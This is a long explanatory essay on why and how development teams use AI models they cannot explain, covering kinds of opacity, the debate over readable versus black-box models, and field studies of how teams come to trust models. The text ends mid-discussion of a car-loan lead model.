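# How developers work with AI components they cannot explain

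## What makes part of an AI system a black box, and for whom?

A component is a black box to a person who can see its inputs and outputs but does not know how it works inside. Many AI systems in daily use contain at least one such component. A bank's fraud alert, a hospital's risk score and a shop's chatbot each depend on a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (a payment, a patient record, a question) into an output (an alert, a score, an answer). Often nobody on the team that runs the system can trace how the model produced its output. The model may be too complex to follow, it may belong to a supplier, or the people who built it may have left. Teams still use such components, and they test them, restrict them, argue about them and have to answer for the results.

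A system is usually called opaque when someone cannot see or follow how it reaches its outputs. A supplier's engineer may know exactly why a score came out high while the customer's engineer has no idea, so the question "is this model a black box?" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

### How a trained model differs from written code

Walmsley's *AI and the Value of Transparency* contrasts machine learning with classical programming, in which humans write the program. For example, a programmer building a spam filter might write a rule that sends any message from an unknown sender containing the word "lottery" to the junk folder. If a customer complains that a message disappeared, the programmer can search for the line responsible and can usually say why it is there, even if the rule is a bad one.

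A machine-learning filter starts from examples. The team gathers a large set of messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and a program turns each message into numbers, for instance a count xᵢ of how often word i occurs. The simplest kind of model attaches a weight wᵢ to every word and computes a score p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here b is a constant, and p always falls between 0 and 1, with a high score meaning "probably spam". The weights start at zero or at random. The training program then works through the examples, and after each one it adjusts every weight a little:

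wᵢ ← wᵢ − η (p − y) xᵢ

In this formula y is 1 if people marked the message as spam and 0 if they did not, and η is a small step size, such as 0.1. Suppose the filter gives a score of 0.3 to a message that people marked as spam. Then p − y is −0.7, and every word that occurs once in the message gains 0.07 in weight. The next message with those words will score higher. The constant b changes in the same way. After many passes, further adjustment stops reducing the error, and the team freezes the weights, which together with the formula make up the model.

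Nobody decided how much weight the word "invoice" should get, but the team did decide which messages to collect, who should label them, what to count, and when to stop. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (2020) describes pattern-finding as a process without human input or intervention. That description applies only to the search itself, because people set up everything around it.

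Neural networks repeat the weighted sum in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Each weight in the simple filter belongs to a word, but a weight in the fourth layer of a network usually doesn't correspond to anything people have a name for. A language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can have many billions of these weights. The code that runs such a network can be short, and an engineer can read all of it. But the same code would behave differently with different weights, so an engineer who reads it learns very little about what the model will do with a given input.

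Repairing a trained model is also different because there is no line of code to correct. The team can add or relabel examples and retrain the model, which may shift every weight, including the ones that worked, or it can leave the model alone and write an ordinary rule around it.

### The model inside a larger system

A deployed model is always part of a larger system. In the spam filter, other code fetches and cleans each message before the model scores it, then compares the score with a threshold that somebody has set. If a manager lowers the threshold for moving messages to junk from 0.9 to 0.7, the same model catches more spam but also sends more legitimate mail, such as invoices, to junk. Somebody else keeps a list of senders whose mail always gets through. Users see a junk folder and a "report spam" button, and their clicks may become labels for the next round of training. Support staff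 answer complaints. An engineer watches for drift, a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, which can worsen its results even if the model stays the same.

When an invoice goes missing, the cause may be the model's learned weights, but it may just as well be the threshold or a list that someone edited two years ago. Developers can easily blame the model for an error that came from the readable code around it.

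People also differ in what they can see of a mail filter. The user sees a folder, and the support agent perhaps sees a score. The engineer has the weights but, for privacy reasons, may not open the customer's mail. The people who labelled the training messages may never have seen the filter. Even a system with a very simple model can be opaque to everyone involved, each for a different reason.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

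Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, sorted these reasons into three forms of opacity. She drew on the computer science literature, companies' public statements about their practices, and some testing and manipulation of code. Her subject was systems that classify and rank people or things, with real consequences, such as spam filters, credit scoring, fraud detection and search engines. A single spam filter, the first example on her list, is enough to show all three forms.

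Part of an AI system can be a black box because a company or state deliberately keeps it secret. A mail provider has good reason not to publish its spam filter's weights, since competitors could copy them and spammers could use them to write messages that get past the filter. The provider's own engineers can inspect the weights, but a firm that buys the filter as a service cannot.

Burrell's next form of opacity is technical illiteracy. Even if the provider published everything, including the code and weights, most of its users, and probably some of the managers who approved the purchase, could not understand the formula above, let alone a neural network.

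The remaining kind of opacity comes from machine learning itself and from the scale at which people have to apply it for it to be useful. It affects even an engineer with full access and years of training. Suppose the filter has weights for 50,000 words and a message contains 300 of them. The engineer can add up the 300 weights and confirm that they produce a score of 0.93, but if no single word contributes much, the engineer has no short answer for a customer who asks why the message got that score. With a neural network, the engineer can still do the sum but no longer knows what the terms stand for.

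Burrell separated secrecy, missing skill and scale because they call for different remedies. Disclosure orders and outside audits address secrecy, while training people or hiring those who already have the skill addresses its absence. These remedies do little about scale. A team that rents a language model through a supplier's interface faces both secrecy and scale, and scale would still be a problem if the supplier handed over the weights.

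Her scheme has no obvious place for a component that departed colleagues left behind, a case that matters to developers. Nobody is hiding the component, the present team has the skill to read it, and it may be quite small. But the reasoning behind it is lost, so the team cannot tell why the threshold is 0.83 or why the training data leave out one region. In practice the component is a black box to the team that now runs it, though it was not to its builders.

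### Explainability and interpretability

*Managing Artificial Intelligence* (Berente, Gu and colleagues, 2021) divides the problem differently, and *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definitions and builds on them. Explainability is "an algorithm's ability to be codified and understood at least by some party", which means that someone can trace how the model turned an input into an output. Interpretability is whether a particular person can make sense of what the model does. Transparency is how much an organisation chooses to disclose, and it corresponds roughly to Burrell's secrecy.

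The simple spam filter is explainable, since an engineer can trace any score back to the weights, but it may not be interpretable at all to a support agent. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues list five groups who may need an explanation: the technical people who build a system, the domain experts who use it (doctors, insurance agents), the people its outputs affect, the managers who decide to adopt it, and regulators. An explanation that satisfies one group can be useless to another. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also cite an earlier observation that most designs meet the demands of their developers rather than those of their eventual users, who tend to know the domain but not the technology.

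People use the words "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Machine-learning researchers often call a model "interpretable" when it is simple enough to read, like a short decision tree, and by "interpretability research" they mean the study of what goes on inside a network. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025) likewise uses "interpretability" for the narrower, technical question of inner workings. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* includes conveying the rationale to human stakeholders in explainability, whereas Berente and colleagues would count that as interpretability. A supplier's claim that a product is explainable therefore means little unless the supplier also says who can explain it and to whom.

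Neither property makes a model correct. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use a framework from older research on decision-support systems that compares the model, the user's mental picture, and the reality both are supposed to match. Any two of these can differ. A clerk may perfectly understand a scoring formula that is wrong about the customers, while a network that nobody understands may fit them well. Opacity removes one way of finding errors. The clerk can notice an absurd weight in the readable formula, but somebody has to catch the network's errors from its results.

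### Steps that no human can survey

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives reasons to doubt that more time or more colleagues would let someone check all the arithmetic in a large computation. He was writing about computer simulations in science, but philosophers have since applied his definition of opacity to AI. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the kind of being X is.

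Study can remove the weaker condition. Humphreys argues that the stronger one holds for most computational science because the calculations are too fast and intricate for any person or team to repeat or follow in practice. He distinguishes this from ordinary division of labour. When a large group of mathematicians divides up a long proof, no one person understands the whole, but people can still understand each part. In a simulation, some parts of the process are beyond anyone's understanding. He says this situation did not exist before the 1940s, when scientists first had electronic computers carry out the steps from theory to application.

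Humphreys acknowledges that much depends on what counts as "epistemically relevant". A step in a proof may seem essential to one mathematician and too trivial to mention to another. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether users of a scientific instrument need to know what happens between input and output to trust its reading. Most arguments about AI components involve the same disagreement. If a spam filter's engineers need to know only its error rate on mail like their own, nearly all of the multiplications inside it are irrelevant and their opacity does little harm. Those multiplications matter a great deal, though, when the engineers have to explain why a particular message went missing.

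Being able to survey every step would not be enough to understand the system. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer good enough to follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape, but could not find turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts. An engineer who logged every multiplication a language model performs while producing one sentence would face a similar problem. In one respect the engineer is worse off than a scientist running a simulation from known equations, because nobody wrote down a theory for the network to apply.

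The philosopher Beisbart later proposed that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Defining opacity by degree suits developers better than a yes-or-no definition, since they often have to choose between components that are all somewhat opaque.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to current language models. He writes that neither their users nor their engineers can survey in real time the steps that lead to an output, and that it is far from obvious that anyone could do so afterwards in every case that matters. A reader objected in a comment that hardly anything modern would pass such a test, including refrigerators and telephones. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so the test is whether the person who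 has to make the decision can follow the process in time. Another reader suggested asking whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the cause of a failure. They usually can for refrigerators and bicycles, and air-crash investigators do so using recorders and recovered wreckage. With a language model, Schliesser argues, investigators may well establish that its output contributed to an accident but still not be confident which instructions or internal states produced that output.

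*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some of the opacity in simulation and machine learning does not arise from any limitation of the observer. If this is right, some parts of these systems are opaque to everyone, and no amount of education or access would change that.

### Boxes that people have stopped opening

Sociologists of science use "black box" to mean something else. Bruno Latour, the French scholar who did much to spread their usage, took the phrase from cybernetics, the postwar study of control and communication. According to Latour's *Science in Action* (1987), cyberneticians drew a little box in place of any machinery too complex to describe, and then needed to know only its input and output.

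He illustrates the point with a computer scientist named John Whittaker, who in 1985 switches on his Eclipse MV/8000 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and brings up a picture of the DNA double helix. In 1980 that computer was a disorderly array of cables and chips, and dozens of engineers were struggling to make it run reliably for more than a few seconds. In 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick could not tell whether DNA had two strands or three. Whittaker uses both the computer and the helix without trouble, and he does not need to ask how the machine works or how DNA is structured. That knowledge is still available to him in textbooks and the user's manual, and a maintenance man comes by every week.

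In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) defines blackboxing as the way scientific and technical work becomes "invisible by its own success". Once a machine runs well or a fact is settled, people attend only to its inputs and outputs. As a result, the more science and technology succeed, the more obscure they become.

Engineers call a component a black box when they cannot explain how it works, whereas Latour calls it blackboxed when people have stopped questioning it. A component can fit one description without the other. In the spam filter, any colleague could explain the forty-line function that strips formatting from incoming mail, but it is blackboxed in Latour's sense because nobody has opened it for years. The filter also has a new neural network whose scores nobody can explain. Latour would not yet call it blackboxed, since two engineers review its mistakes every morning and the head of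 support wants it removed. The network would become a concern if, three years later, it were still inexplicable and the morning reviews had stopped.

A team can treat an inherited dataset or software library as a black box and miss a mistake inside it, even one they have the training to understand. When Watson was trying to fit the components of DNA together, he copied their chemical forms from textbooks, which all agreed. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shared his office, told him the textbooks were wrong and that organic chemists had for years favoured such forms on little evidence. This information was not secret and Watson could understand it, but he had no reason to doubt the textbooks until Donohue corrected him.

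Opening a black box also tends to reveal the people behind it. Tom West, who led the Eclipse project, once got into a building at night to pull the circuit boards out of a rival firm's computer. He thought he could see the company's organisation chart in them, cautious and bureaucratic, with too much protocol between the parts. West said this theory was useful whether or not it was true. Many ethnographers of AI work make a similar but stronger claim, that people keep producing opacity.

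### What observation and interviews can show

Latour concluded from the Eclipse story that researchers should study science and technology while the outcome is still open, because the disputes are no longer visible afterwards. Ethnography, in which the investigator spends months among the people under study and often joins in their work, fits that rule well. Someone who sits with a team can see what its members do when a score looks odd, whom they call, and which checks they skip. Interviews cost less and reach more companies, but they collect only what people remember and are willing to say, which may not be much if their company has secrets to keep. Whittaker's comment on his computer, for example, was "good machine", so an interviewer in 1985 would have learned nothing from him about the cables.

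Both methods use small samples. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used three case studies to identify three mechanisms by which organisations close the gaps between a model, its users and reality. Three cases can show that a mechanism exists and how it works in detail, but not how common it is. A survey can give a better idea of that. MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, for example, collected 1,221 responses from executives around the world in spring 2025. But executives report what their organisation is supposed to be doing, and may never have seen anyone retrain a model.

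Access also skews the sample, because a company that lets a sociologist in for a year is probably more comfortable with its own practices than one that refuses. Fieldworkers can watch a team come to trust a model, but they rarely have the outcome data needed to tell whether that trust was deserved, or a team that worked differently to compare it with, which would be preferable.

The fieldwork for the three case studies was done before November 2024, when the journal received the manuscript, and the paper was not accepted until December 2025. AI components change faster than that. An account of how a manager reacts to a score nobody can explain may hold up for a long time, but details of what the component could and could not do need checking against current systems before anyone relies on them.

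## Why do teams use components they cannot explain?

Much of the research on AI developers has drawn on large technology companies and universities, which often have the resources to investigate a puzzling model. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people who used or directed machine learning, mostly at startups, but also at a few larger companies, a city's analytics office and an investment firm. They recruited through cold emails and personal contacts, so the sample is not representative.

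### Low stakes and a human at the end

Many interviewees were ambivalent about black boxes, particularly where they thought little harm could result. An executive at a shopping startup didn't "mind the unknown of black box" but would mind if it caused harm. The chief operating officer of a healthcare startup saw no need for explanations because the product only supported a human who made the diagnosis. An engineer at a larger shopping company said that, at a minimum, nobody should write a model without some idea of how to tell when it goes wrong. A team can meet that standard without being able to explain the model.

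Several interviewees thought they could learn enough by "poking and prodding", or trying inputs and looking at the outputs. Another executive at the shopping startup said that after the team tuned its recommender to maximise click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click on, the model began to recommend fuzzy pictures and "weird" content. It was meeting its target, but the results were no use to customers, so the team began probing it more strictly. Fuzzy pictures are easy to notice, but Hopkins and Booth also mention a recommender that consistently demotes minority-owned brands, which a team would find only if someone thought to test for it.

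Two real-estate firms were more reluctant. The head of analytics at one called Amazon's tools "good products" but had stopped using proprietary models because they were hard to inspect when problems arose. This interviewee also applied the term "black box" to people, and described letting go of an engineering team that would not explain its work. The other firm kept property valuation with humans, for reasons that had little to do with opacity. Its chief technology officer said that the data were too sparse and that value is not objective, since a property is worth what a buyer pays, even if that is three times the algorithm's figure. The firm was content to use models for regulatory reports on the condition of properties, where lower accuracy was good enough.

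Five interviewees said that a biased model could still be safe because a person could override it or stop using it. Hopkins and Booth call this deferred responsibility and find it troubling, because earlier experiments showed that people tend to follow a model even when they would do better alone. The healthcare executive called the product's blind spots "low risk" because the worst outcome was a $300 procedure in place of one costing $50 to $60, though patients might disagree. The arrangement also lets the developer assume that the clinician will catch mistakes, while the clinician assumes that the developer has already tested for them.

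### Is there a price for a readable model?

The usual argument for a black box is that it performs better. This assumes that accuracy and explainability trade off against each other, so a team that insists on a model people can read must accept more mistakes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She reprints a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, and points out that the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes.

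Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something a person understands, such as age or number of late payments. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A program called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. This model was about as accurate as COMPAS.

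CORELS looks for the list of rules f that makes this sum as small as possible:

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Short models also give staff fewer entries to mistype. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

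The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it first appears, because it shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy, not whether complexity would. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that people could probably understand it if the company published it. Her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but a team that included Rudin entered an additive model, which computes a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. The model won a prize, and she reports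 no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results elsewhere. Take all the models whose error is close to the best achievable:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error of the best model + ε }

She calls the set of models that fit the data about equally well the Rashomon set. Because data are finite, this set may contain many quite different models, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to contain one a person can read. That is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one.

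Later comparisons on tabular data mostly support her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes 16 drug-research tasks on which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, though by a limited margin. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. On six, the best interpretable model beat the best black box or came within 0.02 of it, and on the seventh it trailed by 0.064. But the interpretable group includes XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to have readable features. If the group had contained only logistic regression and decision trees, the gap on one dataset would have been 0.19.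 Additive models tend to lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

Opaque models have also improved since 2018. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that neural networks now match or beat boosted decision trees, long the standard choice for tables. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a way to make part of such a network readable. It modifies a large pretrained model so that every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes in the training data. On 55 datasets, the modified model's accuracy was within 0.2 per cent of the original's. A loan officer could see which past customers counted towards a score and by how much, but a neural network still calculates how closely those customers resemble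 the applicant.

Even additive models can be harder to read than they look. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) warns that different sets of contributions can produce the same predictions. For example, if income and house price rise and fall together, two models can divide the effect differently between them and still produce the same scores, so the income curve from either model may be misleading on its own.

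Readable models do well on tables, but several obstacles keep more teams from using them. The first that Rudin gives is money, since a company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if three published rules could replace its model. Readable models also take more computation and more knowledge of the subject, and many organisations employ nobody who has learned to build them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that, for classification, no measured property of a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best. A team therefore has to try several, and the methods that search hardest for a compact model take much longer to train. One startup in Hopkins and Booth's interviews could not afford to train even its existing model more than once on the same data. Such a firm may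 use a black box without ever learning how a readable model's accuracy would have compared.

### Images and language

Individual pixels have no meaning, so a short list of rules about them would be useless. For images, Rudin therefore changes what counts as interpretable. She describes prototype networks, which learn typical parts from their training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. They then classify a new picture by adding up how closely parts of it resemble those prototypes. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz report that a similar model for breast scans came close to the best available accuracy. They also point out that the meaning of "interpretable" has shifted. A radiologist can see which earlier lesion the model matched to the new one, but a deep neural network still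 measures the similarity.

The objection hardly applies to language yet. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. This left so few connections that they could trace how a model closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. The mechanism has nine connections in total. One part detects the opening mark, another records its type, and a later layer copies the type to the end. Their account of the mechanism for another task, which involves counting brackets, implied that the model would make mistakes on very long lists, and it did.

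Gao and colleagues worked out three mechanisms in sparse models by hand. Each took a researcher about a day, even though it performs a task most programmers would find trivial. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the level of the best models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the weights that remain in sparse models can be explained individually. This is not true of the ordinary, dense models that companies use.

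A team that needs a capable language model therefore cannot choose a readable one. But some jobs may not need a language model. A word-counting model like the spam filter, for example, might sort complaints into five queues nearly as well. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. Comparing the two kinds of model on a task like sorting complaints might take an afternoon.

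### Renting the model from a supplier

Two language-learning startups in Hopkins and Booth's study found that their users expected translations at least as good as Google's. The startups lacked the data and computing power to match that quality and could not afford to pay Google for access, so they built narrower products and risked losing users. Large companies' products had in effect set the standard, and small firms had to pay for a model they could not explain or fall short of that standard.

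The interviews predate ChatGPT, but the amount of computation that Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 suggests that this pressure has grown. A firm that wanted a traceable language model would pay far more for a weaker one. Downloading an open model would remove the secrecy, but the model's size would still make it hard to explain. A firm that rents a closed model therefore loses less explanation than one might expect, though it does lose control, including the ability to keep a version fixed and to investigate faults itself. Any conclusion here about firms' motives is an inference, because Gao and colleagues measured computation and did not ask companies how they choose.

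### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can have good reason to believe a model's results without knowing how it reached them. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that a belief in a result is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff do not need to follow the calculation, but they do need evidence about the program, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

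- tests against known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model
- the history of successful and failed uses
- the judgement of experts

The list comes from work on computer simulations, and they accept that parts of it need adjusting for medical AI.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency alone cannot establish trust. If a hospital adds a second program that displays what the first one is doing, staff then need a reason to trust the display. Rudin distrusts such add-ons for a similar reason: an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself. But the argument does not apply to her three-rule list, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma suggest that insisting on such interpretable models may defeat the purpose of having AI. This assumes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability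 that Rudin disputes. Their case is therefore much stronger for scans than for a risk score calculated from a table of patient records.

In their view, reliability justifies believing a result but does not settle what to do about it. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is at raised risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups may believe the prediction. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of this compelling but still saw "reasons for fear".

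Few of the firms that Hopkins and Booth studied would meet the reliabilist standard. The firms all evaluated their models differently, and hand-picked test cases were central to the process. A data scientist at a pet-care company wanted something closer to a clinical trial, with some veterinary practices randomly assigned to use the model. Testing hand-picked cases can begin a track record, but it usually covers only the failures that someone has already imagined.

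How much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm an error would do. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, compares two image classifiers built in roughly the same way. One detects melanoma, and medical evidence already links a mole's appearance to the disease. The other is meant to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and similar ideas have been used to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan argues that the face classifier needs more independent evidence and closer examination of how it works. Its accuracy score could not show which features it used. When its developers examined it, they found that it relied heavily on superficial features such as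 makeup and hairstyle, although the theory they wanted to test was about the shape of the face.

Sullivan limits the argument to whether a model can help people explain or understand something. She sets deployment aside and allows that some high-stakes uses may need less transparency. But the point about evidence also applies to deployment, and a simple calculation shows roughly how much evidence a team needs. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n. A team that has checked 300 cases without finding a mistake can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, which is enough for recommending shirts. To show that a dosing program goes wrong less than once in 10,000 cases, the team would need about 30,000 cases without an error.

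Grote and Buchholz doubt that choosing a model always requires moral judgements about the consequences of mistakes. They note that nobody has proved that accuracy trades off against explainability, and they argue that once a task is well specified, either one model offers both or one clearly matters more. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a case where accuracy matters more, because scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses to confirm by experiment. The example is convincing largely because scientists test the predictions before relying on them. A bail decision has no such test, and it is hard to say whether accuracy or explainability matters more there without considering what a mistake does to the defendant.

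### When conditions change

The 3/n calculation assumes that future cases will resemble those the team has checked. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from BreezoMeter's proprietary model. Rudin recounts that the model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activity while several other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash on their cars. The model's record on ordinary days, whatever it was, was little guide to how it would perform during a fire. Outsiders could spot the failure by comparing the estimates with other measurements, but they could not find out its cause.

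Sometimes a model's track record is misleading from the start. Rudin also cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. Such a model can score well at the hospital that trained it and much worse at one with different equipment. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions, and cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments that was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. By their account, then, a hospital cannot simply rely on a system's record at another hospital.

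A record of reliability therefore has to specify which version of the model it covers, which people or cases, and over what period. It also needs outcomes that someone established independently, because predictions may go undisputed only because nobody checked them. An organisation can keep its record valid for longer by restricting the model's inputs and what it may do, as the Danish Business Authority has done. A readable model can also fail in new conditions, but a team that knows what has changed can look for the rule that no longer fits before new results come in.

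Three of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees said that shifts in their data during the Covid-19 pandemic had shown them why they needed to track versions. A team can also cause changes itself. At a startup that analysed videos of dogs, each retraining on a larger dataset led to unpredictable drops in performance, so the team added new data only when users' needs required it. That kept the old record valid for longer but delayed the data that might have corrected the model's blind spots. A firm that rents its model may not get to choose when the model changes. The head of analytics who gave up proprietary models had also dealt with undocumented changes to suppliers' interfaces, which often showed up as errors in the firm's data.

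## How do colleagues come to trust a model that none of them can explain?

When a team first decides whether to use a model, it rarely has a long record of independently checked results. People who know different things meet to decide, with some test scores and perhaps a chart. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes such meetings at a large US e-commerce and media company, called DeepNetwork in the paper, where Passi worked as a data scientist between June and November 2017. The company owned more than 100 businesses, and a central team of eight to eleven people built models for them. Passi led two projects there, but the paper's main cases are two that other people led.

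The job let Passi attend ordinary meetings, and the study also draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. But the job also made the business staff polite. They told Passi things like "your team did its best", and Passi had to remind them that this was a research interview. The paper therefore probably understates how critical the business staff were of the data scientists.

### A list that matched the analysts' intuition

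One DeepNetwork business sold customer-management services to clients such as dental practices and car firms, and wanted to know which clients were about to cancel, or "churn". Two data scientists, David and Max, had each built a model. David's used two years of monthly subscription records and was about 20 per cent accurate. Max's used logs of what customers did on the platform and was about 30 per cent accurate.

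"Accuracy" here meant the share of customers flagged as likely to leave who did leave, which data scientists usually call precision. Whether 30 per cent is good depends on how many customers would leave anyway. A list on which 30 in 100 customers cancel is very useful if only 3 in 100 cancel overall, but hardly worth having if 25 in 100 do. Jasper, the business's chief technology officer, estimated roughly that staff contacted about 2,700 customers a month and that 500 might leave. Even if all 500 were among those contacted, they would make up only 19 per cent of that group. By these figures, David's model was barely better than the existing routine, while Max's was a real improvement.

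Martin, the director of data science, was at first "disappointed" in both models, but the disappointment faded even though the scores did not improve. David pointed out that customers leave for reasons no dataset contains, such as an order from their boss. Daniel, the project manager, argued that the business knew more than before, even with poor results. The team also replaced its yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by their probability of leaving, which Martin described as a way to de-emphasise the 30 per cent. Ranking makes sense if staff have time to call only 100 customers, because only the top of the list matters. It can also hide a weak model, unless someone checks how many customers at the top leave.

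Parth, an analyst at the business, had expected 80 or 90 per cent and later described those expectations as "shattered". Yet when he and a fellow analyst, Charles, saw the results in an hour-long meeting, they called them useful within minutes. They were persuaded by a list of the features (measurable attributes of a customer) that weighed most in the models, such as whether the customer had enabled email and how much they used the platform. Martin asked whether the results matched their gut feeling. "Definitely!" said Charles. "These are things we already focus on." Performance scores came up once in the meeting, and the analysts did not look at any customer accounts.

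Parth then asked why a feature the business considered important was missing from the top ten. Daniel replied that the business might already be handling it so well that it no longer separated customers who left from those who stayed. That may have been true, but he could have used the same reply to justify any list.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little the list could prove:

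odds that the model is good, after the check = odds before × P(pass | good model) / P(pass | poor model)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 per cent of good models and 80 per cent of poor ones would put email and platform use near the top, since both kinds learn from the same records. An analyst who was 50 per cent confident that a model was good should become 53 per cent confident after seeing that result. If analysts also accept every mismatch as a discovery, every model passes and the check adds nothing. Any check that a poor model would also pass has the same weakness.

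A mismatch between a model's list of features and people's intuition can be much more informative than a match. Such a list might have exposed the chest X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", because any doctor would have found that feature absurd. Comparing the list with intuition is therefore a reasonable way to catch absurd models, though it works poorly for choosing between plausible ones.

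In another DeepNetwork project, however, business staff judged a model a failure because its results completely matched what they already knew and gave them "no new information". Jasper was open to surprising results, but wanted to know which factors went into them and how the data scientists had weighed those factors, and cared less about the exact algorithm.

The analysts agreed to a pilot to see whether the predictions lowered the churn rate, although the two sides were aiming at different things:

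recall (or sensitivity) = leavers flagged / all leavers
precision = leavers flagged / all customers flagged
specificity = stayers left unflagged / all stayers

Jasper wanted high recall first, so that every customer at risk of leaving got a call, and better precision later. The data scientists had tuned for specificity, so that staff would not waste calls on satisfied customers. A model can achieve high specificity by flagging very few people, but it may then miss most of the customers who are about to leave, which was the mistake Jasper most wanted to avoid.

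### Seventy-six per cent, without the hardest cases

Another DeepNetwork business, AutoServe, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to lenders and dealers. It wanted to predict which leads would get a loan. Credit scores seemed likely to help, but only about 100,000 of roughly a million leads had any credit data, and that data gave a range instead of a score. Suppliers used different ranges, so a score of 490 might appear as 476–525 from one and 451–500 from another.

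AutoServe's analysts believed that applicants with scores above 500 were very likely to get a loan. So Max, who also worked on this project, no longer had to match leads to lenders, only predict whether a lead's score was above or below 500. Many leads scored between 476 and 525, and nobody could tell which side of 500 they were on. Each of Max's attempts to deal with these leads made the model less accurate. He finally deleted them all, and the model reached 76 per cent accuracy.

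As in the churn project, the figure measured precision. Of the leads that the model marked as above 500, 76 per cent were actually above 500. Passi and Jackson note that this beats a coin toss. A better comparison is the share of all leads in the data that were above 500. If that share were 70 per cent, a program that marked every lead as above 500 would have a precision of 70 per cent.

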